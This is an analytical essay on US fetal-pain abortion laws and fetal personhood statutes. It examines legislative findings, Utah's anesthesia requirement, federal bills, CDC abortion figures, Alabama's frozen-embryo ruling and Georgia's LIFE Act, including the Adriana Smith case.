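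Ten other states reused, almost word for word, Nebraska's sentence asserting a compelling interest from the stage at which substantial medical evidence indicates a capacity for pain. Louisiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina added an argument aimed at judges, that this interest is "separate from and independent of" their interest in a viable fetus.

The scientific claims varied much more.

| State | Year | Number of findings | What they claim |
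|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 2013 | None, only a purpose | The state protects life from when the fetus can feel pain |
| Arizona | 2012 | 1 | A fetus can feel pain during an abortion by 20 weeks of gestation |
| South Dakota | 2016 | 2 | A fetus can feel pain by 20 weeks after fertilization |
| Nebraska | 2010 | 5 | A fetus has the structures necessary for pain by 20 weeks after fertilization |
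| Alabama | 2011 | 11 | Details of the nervous system, reactions to harm and the use of anesthesia |
| Wisconsin | 2015 | 13 | Similar details, with a reply to critics |
| Tennessee | 2020 | Not counted by the institute | A fetus may feel pain at 11 to 12 weeks, or even at five and a half |

Some shorter findings claimed more than Nebraska's. South Dakota's legislature found "substantial medical evidence" that a fetus is capable of experiencing pain, whereas Nebraska's had claimed evidence only for the necessary structures. Arizona's single finding goes further still, because the state counts 20 weeks from the last menstrual period, so its claim covers fetuses two weeks younger than Nebraska's. The purpose clause of Arizona's act is also worded more strongly than the finding. The finding refers to "substantial and well-documented" evidence of a capacity for pain, while the purpose clause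 refers to "strong medical evidence that unborn children feel pain during an abortion".

Six of the 23 states measure by gestational age and 17 count from fertilization. Georgia kept the phrase "gestational age" but defined it as postfertilization age, as Nebraska's bill had done before the amendment. Kansas measures its ban by gestational age but dates the appearance of pain receptors in its findings by postfertilization age, so comparing the two requires converting between the measures.

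Most of the longer lists date from 2011 onward. Alabama, Kentucky, Louisiana, Oklahoma, South Carolina and West Virginia each have 11 provisions on the development of the nervous system and the effects of harmful stimuli. Missouri's account starts at about eight weeks of gestation. Readers can check more in these lists than in Nebraska's. But details about when nerves grow don't show which nerves are enough for feeling, and a long list can make the evidence look more settled than it is.

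Mississippi, Oklahoma, South Carolina, West Virginia and Wisconsin also used their findings to answer critics. They rejected the view that pain comes only later in pregnancy, citing children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of the cortex. The legislatures acknowledged an objection, but they presented a contested interpretation of these children as an answer to it. Four of the five states did so after Björn Merker, who did the best-known work on such children, had played down its relevance to fetal pain.

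A rebuttal written into a statute also stays the same when the opposing argument changes. Fitzgerald's recent case against early fetal pain relies heavily on recordings from very premature babies, and evidence about hydranencephaly does not address that case.

Tennessee's lawmakers made the most extreme claim, finding that medical evidence supports the conclusion that a fetus "may feel pain" from around 11 to 12 weeks of gestational age, "or even as early as" five and a half weeks. If the last figure is also gestational age, it falls about two weeks before the first receptors appear in the skin. If it is postfertilization age, it matches the date of the first receptors around the mouth, which can't produce a feeling by themselves. The word "may" makes the finding hard to refute but isn't evidence for it.

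### Findings left out of the code

After a legislature passes an act, officials arrange its lasting provisions by subject in the state's code, which lawyers and the public usually consult. Officials can leave the act's findings out of the code. The Lozier Institute reports that they did so in Mississippi, Texas and Wisconsin, and apparently in Kentucky and Montana.

The findings missing from the code remain in the act as passed, so a court can still read them. But a doctor who looks up the ban in the code may not see the scientific claim behind it, and a legislator who wants to correct that claim will find nothing there to amend. The title of the Wisconsin Legislature's *Engrossed 2015 Senate Bill 179* (2015) refers to a fetus "considered capable of experiencing pain", but without the 13 findings a reader can't tell who considered it so or why.

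Nebraska codified its findings, and the 2019 code lists the 2010 act as their only source, so the legislature had not revised them in nine years. The Nebraska Legislature's *Amendments to LB626*, which Senator Riepe proposed in 2023, would have amended the act but still called it the Pain-Capable Unborn Child Protection Act. By then Derbyshire and Britain's Royal College had revised their positions in opposite directions, but the findings reflected neither change.

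### The comparison with brain death

Legislatures handled the question of brain death differently. Doctors used to declare death when a patient's heart and breathing had stopped for good. Once ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, doctors needed to know whether that patient was dead.

Most states adopted some form of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1980 model law. Under it, a person is dead when circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or when all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, have irreversibly stopped. Doctors must determine death by "accepted medical standards".

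This law rests on broad agreement among doctors that someone who meets the tests for brain death will never wake up or breathe unaided again, which they can check by following patients over time. Whether such a person is dead is partly a philosophical question, which the act settles by definition. Nebraska's legislature had no comparable outcomes to rely on, because nobody can later ask a fetus whether it was in pain, but it still presented its answer as a conclusion drawn from the evidence.

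The death act also leaves the choice of tests to doctors, who can improve them without a new law. This approach would not have helped the sponsors of Nebraska's ban, because the leading medical reviews put the start of pain later than 22 weeks of gestation. A ban tied to accepted medical standards would have begun later or not at all. Opponents of abortion could reply that bodies such as ACOG are parties to the dispute and should not control the answer. That is a reason to choose the experts carefully, but writing one side's reading of the science into law does not solve the problem.

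Some religious communities reject brain death as a definition of death, and New Jersey allows a religious exemption. Some patients who pass the standard tests for brain death still have activity in the part of the brain that regulates hormones, although the model Uniform Determination of Death Act requires the loss of "all functions". An effort to revise the act stalled in 2023 because the drafters could not agree. Even a definition with broad medical support can fail to match medical practice when its wording is too exact.

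### A checklist for reading a finding

1. How strong is the claim? "Has the structures", "can feel", "may feel" and "there is substantial evidence" mean different things. Compare the findings with the title and the purpose clause, where the hedges often disappear.
2. What is the source? Look for a named study, then check whether its subjects match the beings in the finding, including how the researchers counted their age.
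3. How old is the evidence? The date of the vote shows only the latest it can be. A state that copies another's findings in 2016 may be repeating a reading of the science from 2010.
4. What contrary evidence did the legislature have? Read the hearing record beside the findings, and look for the best review that reaches the opposite conclusion.
5. Who can revise the finding, and what would make them do it? If only a new act can change it and nothing obliges the legislature to look again, expect the finding to stay as it is.

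## Deciding what a finding of pain requires: warnings, anesthesia or a ban

In December 2006, more than three years before Nebraska's ban, the U.S. House of Representatives voted on a bill with very similar findings. The *Unborn Child Pain Awareness Act of 2006* (2006), as printed in the Congressional Record, covers the structures for pain at 20 weeks postfertilization, anesthesia in fetal surgery and the humane slaughter of livestock. It also contains the phrase "Expert testimony confirms", which reappeared in Nebraska's first draft. The federal bill would have required doctors to warn women about fetal pain and tell them about drugs for the fetus, but it would not have banned any abortions.

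The federal bill also included a finding, absent from Nebraska's first draft, that drugs given directly to the fetus can reduce the pain. That is a good reason to offer the drugs, and it weakens the case for a ban.

A finding of pain can therefore lead to different laws, depending on what else the legislature believes.

| Remedy | Example | What it assumes besides pain |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Federal bill, 2006 | Women should hear about the pain before they decide |
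| Anesthesia | Utah, 2016 | A drug can relieve the pain at an acceptable risk to the woman |
| Ban | Nebraska, 2010 | Killing the fetus is wrong even if it is painless, or no drug can prevent the pain; and this outweighs the woman's claim not to stay pregnant |

### Warning the woman

The 2006 bill covered abortions from 20 weeks after fertilization. Doctors would have had to offer each woman a government brochure stating that there was "substantial evidence" that "the process of being killed in an abortion" would cause her unborn child pain, even if she received a painkiller herself. The bill dictated this wording but also required the brochure to be "objective and nonjudgmental". The woman would then have had to sign a form requesting or refusing pain-relieving drugs for the fetus. Doctors could have added their own view of the evidence. Those who broke the rules would have faced a civil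 penalty of up to $100,000 for a first offense.

The sponsor, Representative Chris Smith, presented the bill as a minimum. "We ought to at least allow that child pain medication," he told the House, according to Catholic News Agency's *Unborn Child Pain Awareness Act loses vote in House*. No federal law forbade the medication, so the bill would mainly have changed the information women received and the forms they signed.

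The House voted 250 to 162 for the Unborn Child Pain Awareness Act, with 40 Democrats in favor and nine Republicans against (ProPublica, *House Vote 526*). The bill failed because its supporters had used a procedure that limits debate but requires a two-thirds majority, and they were 25 votes short. Levey reported in *Fetal pain bill fails in House* that the bill would clearly have stalled in the Senate, and that its backers wanted a symbolic victory before Democrats took control of Congress. ACOG, the obstetricians' college, had opposed it, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Unborn Child Pain Awareness Act rejected* (2007).

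By 2008, according to Americans United for Life, Arkansas, Louisiana, Minnesota and Oklahoma required doctors to tell women seeking abortions that a fetus might feel pain at 20 weeks of gestation. Georgia required doctors to mention that the state had information on its website. By 2014 twelve states required written material on fetal pain. Americans United for Life defended such laws by arguing that women have a right to all the available medical information about their decision.

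This is a good argument for an accurate warning. The federal brochure would have told women that they might face some risk from drugs given to the fetus, but its required text didn't mention that any scientist doubted the claim about pain. A woman who wanted all the available information would also want to know that, according to leading reviews, pain was unlikely at that stage.

A warning about fetal pain relieves pain only if the woman asks for pain-relieving drugs and a doctor can give them. Utah gave women the option to request these drugs in 2009. Seven years later, *Doctors unsure how to comply with new Utah fetal pain law* (Price and Golden, 2016) reported that nobody had data on how many women had taken the option or how doctors had given the drugs.

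### Utah's anesthesia requirement

State Senator Curt Bramble originally wanted Utah to ban abortion at 20 weeks. The legislature's lawyers warned him that a ban would probably be unconstitutional, so he proposed compulsory anesthesia instead. He thought that if the state could not save the fetus's life, it should at least protect the fetus from pain, as he explained in *Abortion Providers in Utah Prepare for New Anesthesia Requirement* (2016), a report by the Utah public radio station KUER.

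The law took effect in May 2016 and was the first of its kind in the country. From 20 weeks of gestational age, two weeks earlier than Nebraska's ban, a doctor must give an anesthetic or painkiller to "eliminate or alleviate organic pain" to the fetus. The Utah Legislature's *Protecting Unborn Children Amendments* (2016), the bill as amended that March, shows what legislators deleted from the 2009 law:

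- the condition that the woman consent to the drug
- the duty to tell her about the drug's medical risks
- a clause protecting doctors who gave their opinion on whether the drug was advisable

A committee also softened the warning that doctors must give. The warning had referred to evidence that a fetus at 20 weeks "is" capable of feeling pain, and the committee changed "is" to "may be". The bill therefore made the drug compulsory on the basis of a more tentative claim.

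Doctors said they did not know how to comply. Sean Esplin, who performed abortions in emergencies, saw two risky ways to follow a strict reading of the law, which were putting a needle into the umbilical cord or giving the woman general anesthesia (Golden 2017, *Utah's anesthesia abortion law unenforced*). General anesthesia would make her unconscious and probably require a breathing tube, according to KERO's *Utah governor signs bill requiring abortion anesthesia*, which also mentions a heavy dose of narcotics as an alternative. Cara Heuser, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy, told KUER that she could not put a woman in labor under anesthesia. Some of her patients chose to have labor induced so that they could hold a baby who had little chance of surviving.

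David Turok, who performed abortions at the Planned Parenthood clinic, thought the moderate sedation he already gave women was probably enough. He also thought there was no pain to relieve. His colleague Leah Torres asked legislators, the governor's office and the attorney general's office what to do, and they suggested she see a lawyer.

Bramble said it was not the legislature's job to tell doctors how to comply with Utah's law, and compared this to setting standards for builders without telling them how to build a house. An inspector can check a house against a building code, but Utah's law named no drug or dose, and nobody can directly measure whether a fetus's pain has eased.

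Nine months after the law took effect, the state's only licensed clinic for elective abortions at that stage told Golden that its doctors had changed nothing. The attorney general's office knew of no investigations and suggested asking the health department, which said the law "didn't task us" with writing guidance. Under the bill, a doctor who failed to give the warnings could lose their license, whereas the attorney general's spokesman expected violations of the law to bring a fine of at most $750.

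Golden's evidence comes from interviews, not patients' records. But if the clinic's account is right, the law gave no added protection to a fetus that could feel pain. Planned Parenthood didn't challenge the law in court, partly because its doctors could continue practicing as before.

### Why a ban needs a further premise

The House passed a national ban on abortion from 20 weeks postfertilization in 2013 by 228 votes to 196, in 2015 by 242 to 184 and in 2017 by 237 to 189. None of the bills reached a final vote in the Senate, where supporters needed 60 votes to advance them. They got 54 in 2015, 51 in 2018 and 53 in 2020.

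The main objection to basing such a ban on pain is that if a drug can prevent the pain, preventing it no longer justifies forbidding the abortion. Cohen, a law professor, and Sayeed, a doctor who treats newborns, argue this in *Fetal Pain, Abortion, Viability and the Constitution* (2011). They thought standard opioids could dull anything a fetus might feel. Nebraska's legislature had itself found that pain medication reduced stress responses in fetuses.

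The Utah doctors' difficulties suggest that Cohen and Sayeed were too confident about the drugs. If no drug could safely reach the fetus, a ban might be the only sure way to prevent the pain. But someone who supports a ban for that reason should stop supporting it once doctors find a safe method, which few supporters would do.

Supporters have a better reply, that pain was never the whole harm. On this view, the capacity for pain shows that the fetus is already someone who can be wronged, so killing it under anesthesia still wrongs it. Giving a newborn morphine first would not excuse killing it. Nebraska's stated purpose fits this view, since it refers to protecting the lives of fetuses that can feel pain. Cohen and Sayeed concede that their point about drugs does not answer this version of the argument.

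This version still faces Colb's two objections, about cows and pigs and about the woman's claim over her own body.

A more modest defense combines pain with the state's interest in fetal life. That interest grows during pregnancy, and pain might make it strong enough to justify a ban before viability. Cohen and Sayeed consider this more persuasive than relying on pain alone, but the same objection applies. If a drug removes the pain, the interest in life is again too weak by itself to justify a ban.

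Cohen and Sayeed also adapt a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A woman wakes up connected to a violinist, who will die unless he uses her kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought the woman was entitled to disconnect herself. Cohen and Sayeed ask whether that changes if disconnection would cause him great pain. They think she would still be entitled to do it, but that if a painless method were also available, the state might require her to use it even if it burdened her somewhat. Pain would then justify a rule about the method, such as Utah's, but not a ban. They admit that other people may not share this intuition.

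Another of their examples shows how doctors treat possible pain outside abortion. Two women seek abortions at an Omaha clinic at 22 weeks and five days of gestation, and the clinic turns both away because of the ban. One then goes into labor, gives birth and asks the doctors to keep the baby comfortable rather than try to save it. In 2011 American doctors would generally have agreed, because so few babies born before 23 weeks survived without serious disability. The act didn't require them to do otherwise. The baby's possible pain is a reason to give pain relief, but nobody concludes from it that the baby must be kept alive. A supporter of the ban can answer that letting a baby die is different from killing it, but that answer relies on a premise about killing rather than pain.

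### How many abortions a 20-week rule could reach

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Abortion Surveillance* report for 2022, which uses figures that states report voluntarily, gives the stage of pregnancy for 457,485 abortions in 41 areas. Of these, 4,896 (1.1 percent) took place at 21 weeks of gestation or later. Applying that share to all 613,383 abortions reported that year gives about 6,600 at that stage.

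The true number was probably higher, because California, Maryland, New Hampshire and New Jersey reported nothing. Kamman (2026), in *Over 1M abortions took place in US last year*, reports an estimate of more than a million abortions in 2025. If 1.1 percent of those took place at 21 weeks or later, that would be about 11,000 abortions. That figure may be too high, because much of the recent growth is in pills prescribed online, which women mostly take early in pregnancy.

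A ban like Nebraska's would affect fewer abortions than these figures suggest, because it starts at 22 weeks and has medical exceptions. A rule like Utah's starts at 20 weeks, so it would also affect some of the 6,892 abortions the CDC counted at 18 to 20 weeks. A national rule could plausibly affect several thousand abortions a year, or around one in a hundred. The number in a single state can be tiny. Utah recorded 30 abortions at 21 weeks or later in 2022, and Nebraska, with its ban in force, recorded 13.

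In the 36 areas that reported every year, 1.2 percent of abortions took place at 21 weeks or later in both 2013 and 2022, although more states had passed bans in between. These figures can't show how many abortions the bans prevented, since some women may have had earlier abortions because of a ban, while others traveled. In New Mexico, where 62 percent of abortion patients came from elsewhere, 4.1 percent of abortions took place at 21 weeks or later.

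New (2026) complains in *CDC Continues to Delay Releasing Abortion Data* that the CDC has published no abortion data for any year after 2022. New works with the anti-abortion Lozier Institute, but researchers on either side need newer figures.

General polls on abortion are a poor guide to what people think of these laws. *What the data says about abortion in the U.S.* (Diamant, Leppert and Mohamed, 2026) reports that in January 2026, 60 percent of American adults said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 38 percent said it should be illegal in all or most. Those answers don't refer to weeks of pregnancy or pain. Someone who wants abortion to be legal in most cases could still favor a ban that affects one in a hundred abortions. A useful poll would ask separately about warnings, anesthesia and bans, without first telling people that the fetus feels pain.

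### What the choice of remedy reveals

Bramble switched from a ban to anesthesia because of legal advice, and his belief about fetal pain did not change. The switch shows that pain was not his main reason for wanting a ban, but it doesn't make his concern about pain insincere. Someone who opposes killing the fetus can consistently want its death to be painless if the law allows the killing. Mary Taylor, the president of Pro-Life Utah, also preferred a ban. She told Price and Golden that the law's biggest benefit would be greater awareness of fetal pain.

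The exceptions to a law are another clue. Utah's bill first excused doctors when an emergency prevented them from giving the drug. Legislators replaced this with an exception for abortions needed to save the woman's life or prevent serious, permanent injury, and added another for fetuses with lethal defects. A separate exception already covered cases where the drug would endanger the woman. The new exceptions may have been kind to families in terrible situations, but they depend on the reason for the abortion. A fetus that is going to die anyway may feel as much pain as a healthy one, unless the defect affects its brain.

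A law concerned only with pain would apply wherever the same pain might occur. Montana's legislature came closer to this in 2015, when it passed a bill requiring fetal anesthesia before surgery in general, including abortions, from 20 weeks, but the governor vetoed it. A law concerned only with pain would also fund research on which drugs work, include instructions for doctors on using them and require checks on whether doctors did so, none of which Utah's legislature provided for.

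Opponents of these laws face a similar test. Their objections to a ban and to compulsory anesthesia don't apply to offering pain relief when the woman wants it and the added risk is small.

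## Defining the fetus as a person, and what followed

A legislature that bans abortion because of fetal pain has to decide when pain begins. One that defines the fetus as a person can skip that question, but the effects of the definition depend on every other law that uses the word "person" or "child", from murder statutes to income tax law.

Lens's distinction between calling a fetus a person and giving that person rights helps to sort these laws. Most of them, such as wrongful death laws and prenatal child support, give rights only to parents. Lens considers a law dangerous if it gives the fetus rights of its own, for example by appointing a guardian to represent it in court or treating it as a separate patient under the federal law on emergency care. But the distinction leaves out the new duties that a definition can put on doctors, clinics and pregnant women without giving the fetus any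 rights, and much of the trouble has come from those duties.

### An amendment, then a bill

Members of Congress introduced a Human Life Amendment to the Constitution within days of *Roe*, according to *The Legal Assault on Pregnant People’s Personhood* (2024), a report by Pregnancy Justice, which opposes fetal personhood. *Fetal Personhood Law In the United States*, a timeline by Legal Voice, another opponent, counts more than 300 such proposals since 1973. Only one reached a floor vote, in the Senate in 1983. It declared that the Constitution secures no right to abortion, roughly what *Dobbs* later held, but did not define anyone as a person. It failed 49 to 50, short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

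The Human Life Bill of 1981 was an attempt to avoid the two-thirds vote in Congress needed to propose a constitutional amendment. In *Roe*, the Supreme Court had declined to decide when life begins, but conceded that the case for abortion rights would collapse if the fetus were a person under the Fourteenth Amendment. Section 5 of that amendment lets Congress enforce it through legislation. Stephen Galebach, the lawyer behind the bill, reasoned that Congress could therefore answer the question by an ordinary majority and declare that "person" includes all human life.

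But the Court had already decided the legal question in *Roe*, where it held that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment does not include the unborn. A finding about biology does not change what a word in the Constitution means. In 1997 the Court held that Section 5 lets Congress enforce the amendment's rights but not redefine them. Members of Congress still introduce a Life at Conception Act on much the same theory, most recently in 2025.

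Supporters of fetal personhood disagreed about what equality for the unborn would mean. *What Personhood Means*, drawing on Mary Ziegler's history of the movement, describes how Robert Byrn, an early advocate, argued that equality required the government to protect its most vulnerable people, whether Black Americans or fetuses. Later advocates, writing during a white backlash against civil rights, argued instead that the law should ignore a fetus's location in the womb just as it should ignore race. Supporters still disagree about whether to prosecute women who have abortions.

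One early advocate admitted that the unborn would need more rights than other people have. A 1989 Supreme Court case shows why. Wisconsin officials failed to act on repeated reports that a father was beating his four-year-old son, Joshua DeShaney, and the father eventually caused him permanent brain damage. Joshua was undoubtedly a person, but the Court held that the state had not violated his constitutional rights by failing to protect him.

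### Missouri's preamble

In 1986, Missouri enacted an abortion statute whose preamble declared that every human life starts at conception and that the unborn have "protectable interests" in staying alive and healthy. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the statute in 1989 and left the preamble in place, partly because its legal effect was still unclear. The Court called the language a value judgment and declined to rule on its meaning until state courts had applied it.

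Missouri's supreme court then treated the preamble as an instruction for reading other statutes, and lawyers invoked it in other cases. According to Pregnancy Justice, one litigant asked a court to count a child molestation victim's age from conception, which would have made the child old enough for the defendant to escape conviction. An appeals court refused. Prosecutors used the preamble against women for their conduct during pregnancy, even though the law expressly ruled out actions against a woman for failing to care for herself properly. KFF Health News' *A Brain-Dead Pregnant Woman Was Kept Alive in Georgia* mentions a more recent lawsuit, over a fatal workplace accident, that raised the question of whether a fetus can be an employee. The question matters because injured employees usually have to claim workers' compensation instead of suing.

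### Killing a fetus as a separate crime

Fetal homicide laws let prosecutors charge an attacker with killing a pregnant woman's fetus. California's murder law covers the unlawful killing of "a human being, or a fetus", without redefining "human being". Of the 38 states with fetal homicide laws in 2024, Pregnancy Justice counted seven that had instead redefined a term such as "person" or "human being" in their homicide code. At least five states defined "person" to include a fetus throughout their criminal code.

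Congress passed the Unborn Victims of Violence Act in 2004. It makes harming a "child in utero" during certain federal crimes a separate offense. The term covers any member of the species *Homo sapiens* in the womb, at any stage of development. The act exempts abortions to which the pregnant woman consents, medical treatment and anything she does herself. Opponents proposed raising the penalty for ending a pregnancy without recognizing a second victim, and the Senate rejected that version by one vote. Both versions punished the attacker, so the dispute was mostly about how the law should define the fetus.

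Lens argues that fetal homicide laws create no fetal rights, because homicide laws deter killing without giving anyone a right not to be killed. That is a narrow idea of a right. Most people would say that the law against murder protects their right to life, and supporters of fetal homicide laws would say the same about a fetus.

### What voters rejected and what they accepted

Campaigners also took personhood to the voters, who rejected it by wide margins.

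| Measure | Whom it would have covered | Voted no |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2008 | Every human being from fertilization, as a "person" | 73% |
| Colorado, 2010 | Every human being from the start of biological development, as a "person" | 71% |
| Mississippi, 2011 | Every human being from fertilization or cloning, as a "person" | 58% |
| Colorado, 2014 | Unborn human beings, in the criminal code and wrongful death law | 65% |
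| North Dakota, 2014 | Every human being at any stage of development, with a right to life | 64% |

The Mississippi result surprised people because the state was so conservative on abortion. Opponents had focused on how the measure might affect birth control and in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which a laboratory fertilizes eggs outside the body.

Alabama's voters approved a vaguer measure in 2018, with 59 percent in favor. It declared that state policy was to support "the rights of unborn children" and the sanctity of life before birth, but it did not define "person" or mention fertilization. Reingold, Heipt and Macías Ortega note in *Fetal ‘Personhood’ on the Global Stage*, a critical comparison with other countries, that the measure's backers presented it more as an assertion of values than as a change in policy.

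### Alabama's frozen embryos

Three couples who had already had children through IVF stored their remaining embryos at a clinic in a Mobile hospital. A patient wandered into the unlocked storage room, picked up several embryos, and dropped them because they were so cold that they burned the patient's hand. The couples sued under Alabama's 1872 Wrongful Death of a Minor Act. The trial judge dismissed those claims, ruling that a frozen embryo is not a "child".

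On February 16, 2024, the state supreme court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. The Federalist Society's *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* (2024) describes the ruling as the first in America to treat frozen embryos as children under a wrongful death law. Alabama's courts already applied the state's wrongful death act to a fetus in the womb, so the majority asked whether the act contained an "unwritten exception" for embryos outside the womb, and found none. The clinic pointed out that the state's homicide law covered unborn children only in the womb, but the judges would not apply that limit to the wrongful death act.

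In the Supreme Court of Alabama's *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.*, the majority also drew support from the 2018 amendment, treating a statement of values as a rule for interpreting a law passed 146 years earlier. The majority reasoned that if the meaning of "child" was in doubt, the amendment required judges to choose the reading that protected the unborn.

Three major IVF providers then paused treatment. IVF often creates more embryos than a patient will use, and some do not survive freezing or thawing, so clinics could be sued for wrongful death over routine work. Crockin and Nardi report in *Alabama Supreme Court Rules Frozen Embryos are “Unborn Children”* that Justice Greg Cook had predicted a dramatic reduction in IVF in his dissent.

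The legislature passed an immunity law 19 days after the ruling, by 81 votes to 12 in the House and 29 to 1 in the Senate, and Governor Kay Ivey signed it the same night. According to The 19th (2024), Terri Collins, who carried the bill in the House, had also sponsored the state's 2019 near-total abortion ban. The immunity clause in the Alabama Legislature's *House Health Reported Substitute for SB159* (2024) protects people who provide or receive IVF from lawsuits and prosecution over an embryo's death, "notwithstanding any provision of law". Patients can still sue the manufacturers of IVF products, but the law limits the damages.

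Ivey called the law a "short-term measure", and Schonert (2024) noted that it did not address the court's decision about personhood. A frozen embryo in Alabama is therefore still a child under the wrongful death act, but its death during IVF usually has no legal consequences. The law may prevent future couples from suing a careless clinic, which is what the three couples had set out to do.

By Lens's test, the ruling created no embryo rights, because the claim belonged to the parents. Clinics stopped treatment anyway because the ruling exposed them to liability. A legislator who considered only the rights a definition gives the new person would have missed this effect.

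Louisiana's statute makes a viable IVF embryo a juridical person that nobody may intentionally destroy. Reingold and colleagues report that most of the state's fertility clinics therefore store embryos in other states, which makes treatment more expensive. This burdens patients, but the clinics knew the rule in advance and could plan around it.

### Georgia's tax exemption and the Adriana Smith case

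Georgia's Living Infants Fairness and Equality (LIFE) Act of 2019 took effect in 2022, after *Dobbs*. It bans most abortions once a doctor can detect cardiac activity, at about six weeks. It also describes unborn children as "a class of living, distinct persons" and makes them natural persons under state law. Under the act, parents can claim a fetus with a detectable heartbeat as a dependent on their state taxes, officials must include it in population counts, and a pregnant woman can seek child support. The legislature did not specify what should happen if the pregnant woman dies.

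In February 2025 doctors at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta declared Adriana Smith, a 30-year-old nurse, brain-dead. She was about nine weeks pregnant. The hospital kept her body on life support for nearly four months, until doctors delivered her son by emergency cesarean section on June 13. He weighed 1 pound 13 ounces. The hospital took Smith off life support four days later. The baby went home in February 2026, according to the anti-abortion group Live Action.

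Her mother, April Newkirk, said doctors had told the family that Georgia law required this. She said "we should have had a choice", but did not say the family would have ended the pregnancy. She later said they had intended to continue life support until the birth. Legal Voice states in its timeline that the hospital acted against Smith's wishes, but nobody has made those wishes public.

The hospital's explanation changed. In May 2025 it said that its doctors' recommendations complied with "Georgia's abortion laws" and any other law that applied. *'Nightmare': Woman kept on life support for months due to abortion ban* (Scott, Fasano and colleagues, 2025) quotes a later statement to ABC News that did not mention abortion law. In that statement, the hospital said it relies on a patient's written instructions or legal representative when the patient cannot speak, and that Smith's representative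 had refused to let it discuss her care. The public evidence therefore does not show for certain how much the LIFE Act influenced the decision.

Republicans who supported the law disagreed about what it required. Attorney General Chris Carr said the law did not require life support after brain death, because removing life support is not an act "with the purpose to terminate a pregnancy". The head of a conservative Christian group agreed. Senator Ed Setzler, who wrote the law, thought the hospital had acted appropriately and called the law "an appropriate check" on removing life support from a pregnant woman.

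Carr's reading of the abortion ban is convincing, but his stated reason did not address homicide, which the hospital's lawyers also had to consider. If a fetus is a natural person, a prosecutor might argue that switching off the ventilator kills a person. Allison Whelan, a law professor interviewed in *Under Georgia’s abortion law, mothers’ end-of-life wishes can be overruled* (Prabhu, 2025), thought a hospital would rather face a malpractice suit than a criminal charge. Democrats in the legislature asked Carr for a formal legal opinion (WUGA, *Democrats press Georgia Attorney General Chris Carr to issue formal legal opinion*, 2025).

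Anti-abortion groups blamed a different statute. Live Action argues that Georgia's law on living wills allows a pregnant patient to be removed from life support only if the fetus is not viable and the patient has asked for withdrawal in writing, and that Smith met only one of these conditions. This may be part of the explanation, but Smith was already legally dead, and it is not obvious that a law about the wishes of dying patients applies to someone who has died. Thaddeus Pope, a lawyer and bioethicist, told Michigan Public that the law did not require continued treatment (*Hospital tells family brain-dead Georgia woman must carry fetus*, 2025).

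State Representative Park Cannon proposed "Adriana's Law", which would give a patient's written instructions priority over the LIFE Act. The bill would settle only cases in which the patient had left such instructions.

### The law in late 2026

The National Partnership for Women & Families, which opposes fetal personhood laws, counted 17 states with such laws that apply to criminal or civil law, and at least 24 with personhood language in their abortion bans (*10 Things Everyone Needs To Know About Personhood Laws*, September 2026). In 2024, Pregnancy Justice counted 11 states with personhood language broad enough to affect all their laws. The groups counted different things, so the figures do not show that six states passed such laws between the two counts. Pregnancy Justice also found that every state and territory treats a fetus as a "person", "minor" or "child" for at least one purpose.

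Legislators continue to propose broader laws. Legal Voice reports that in 2025 legislators in eleven states introduced bills to classify abortion as homicide, and that Kansas passed a law providing for child support from conception and a tax exemption for fetuses. *2026 Repro Wrap Up* (Davis, Lubinsky and colleagues, 2026), a review by an abortion-rights group, describes a South Carolina bill that would have punished women who had abortions with up to two years in prison. The bill failed, and some Republicans thought it went too far. The Trump administration defined frozen embryos as "children" in a funding notice for an embryo adoption program.

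In 2012, Wyoming conservatives protested the federal health insurance law by backing a broad provision in the state constitution that gives citizens a right to make their own health care decisions. In January 2026, the state supreme court struck down a total abortion ban because of that provision. The legislature then passed a six-week ban, which a judge blocked in April.

Georgia's LIFE Act may now face a political challenge. Davis and colleagues report that Democrats won the governorship and the state house in November 2026. Later that month, an anti-abortion outlet published a call to defend the act.

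### The case for a single rule

Supporters of fetal personhood laws want a single legal definition of a person. Griffin (2026) argues in *Georgia Must Protect Its Heartbeat Law That Saves Babies From Abortion* that the law's great merit is giving unborn children "the same rights as any other human being". Without such a rule, a state can treat a fetus as a homicide victim when an attacker kills it but not as a person when a doctor aborts it. Some advocates argue that this denies the fetus equal protection of the laws.

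A single rule also leaves less for judges to decide. The Alabama majority thought the legislature should write any exception it wanted for embryos, and within three weeks it did. Grieving parents benefit too. Lens, who opposes fetal rights, warns abortion-rights groups that blocking a wrongful death bill does nothing for abortion rights but leaves parents unable to sue over the loss of a child they wanted.

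However, consent is another explanation for the difference between the attacker and the doctor, because the woman consented only to what the doctor did. The single rule was also unclear in practice, since Setzler and Carr disagreed about Smith while reading the same definition.

### Prosecutions and medical care

The critics' best evidence is the prosecution of women over their own pregnancies. Alabama passed its chemical endangerment law in 2006, mainly to protect children from home drug laboratories. The state supreme court later held that "child" in that law includes the unborn from the earliest stage, and the highest courts of Oklahoma and South Carolina extended similar laws to fetuses. ProPublica's *A Cop Was Charged With Causing His Wife's Miscarriage* (Yurkanin, 2026) identified more than 40 pregnant women arrested in one Alabama county over 14 years after positive drug tests. One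 former nurse, who said her baby was born healthy, spent nearly a year in prison. The same justice system was lenient with a police officer charged with causing his wife's miscarriage.

The National Partnership counts more than 1,400 pregnancy-related cases nationally. Such totals combine very different charges. Many are for drug use, and some supporters would defend those charges as a way to protect children. The totals also include prosecutions under statutes that never mention personhood. The Alabama cases, though, are directly linked to personhood, because the charge depended on the court's reading of "child". Prosecutors can also bring charges that a court is unlikely to accept. CBS News' *Georgia's first baby box lets parents safely and anonymously surrender newborns* includes a report on a Georgia woman charged with murder after police said she took pills to end her pregnancy. The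 judge set bond on the murder charge at $1.

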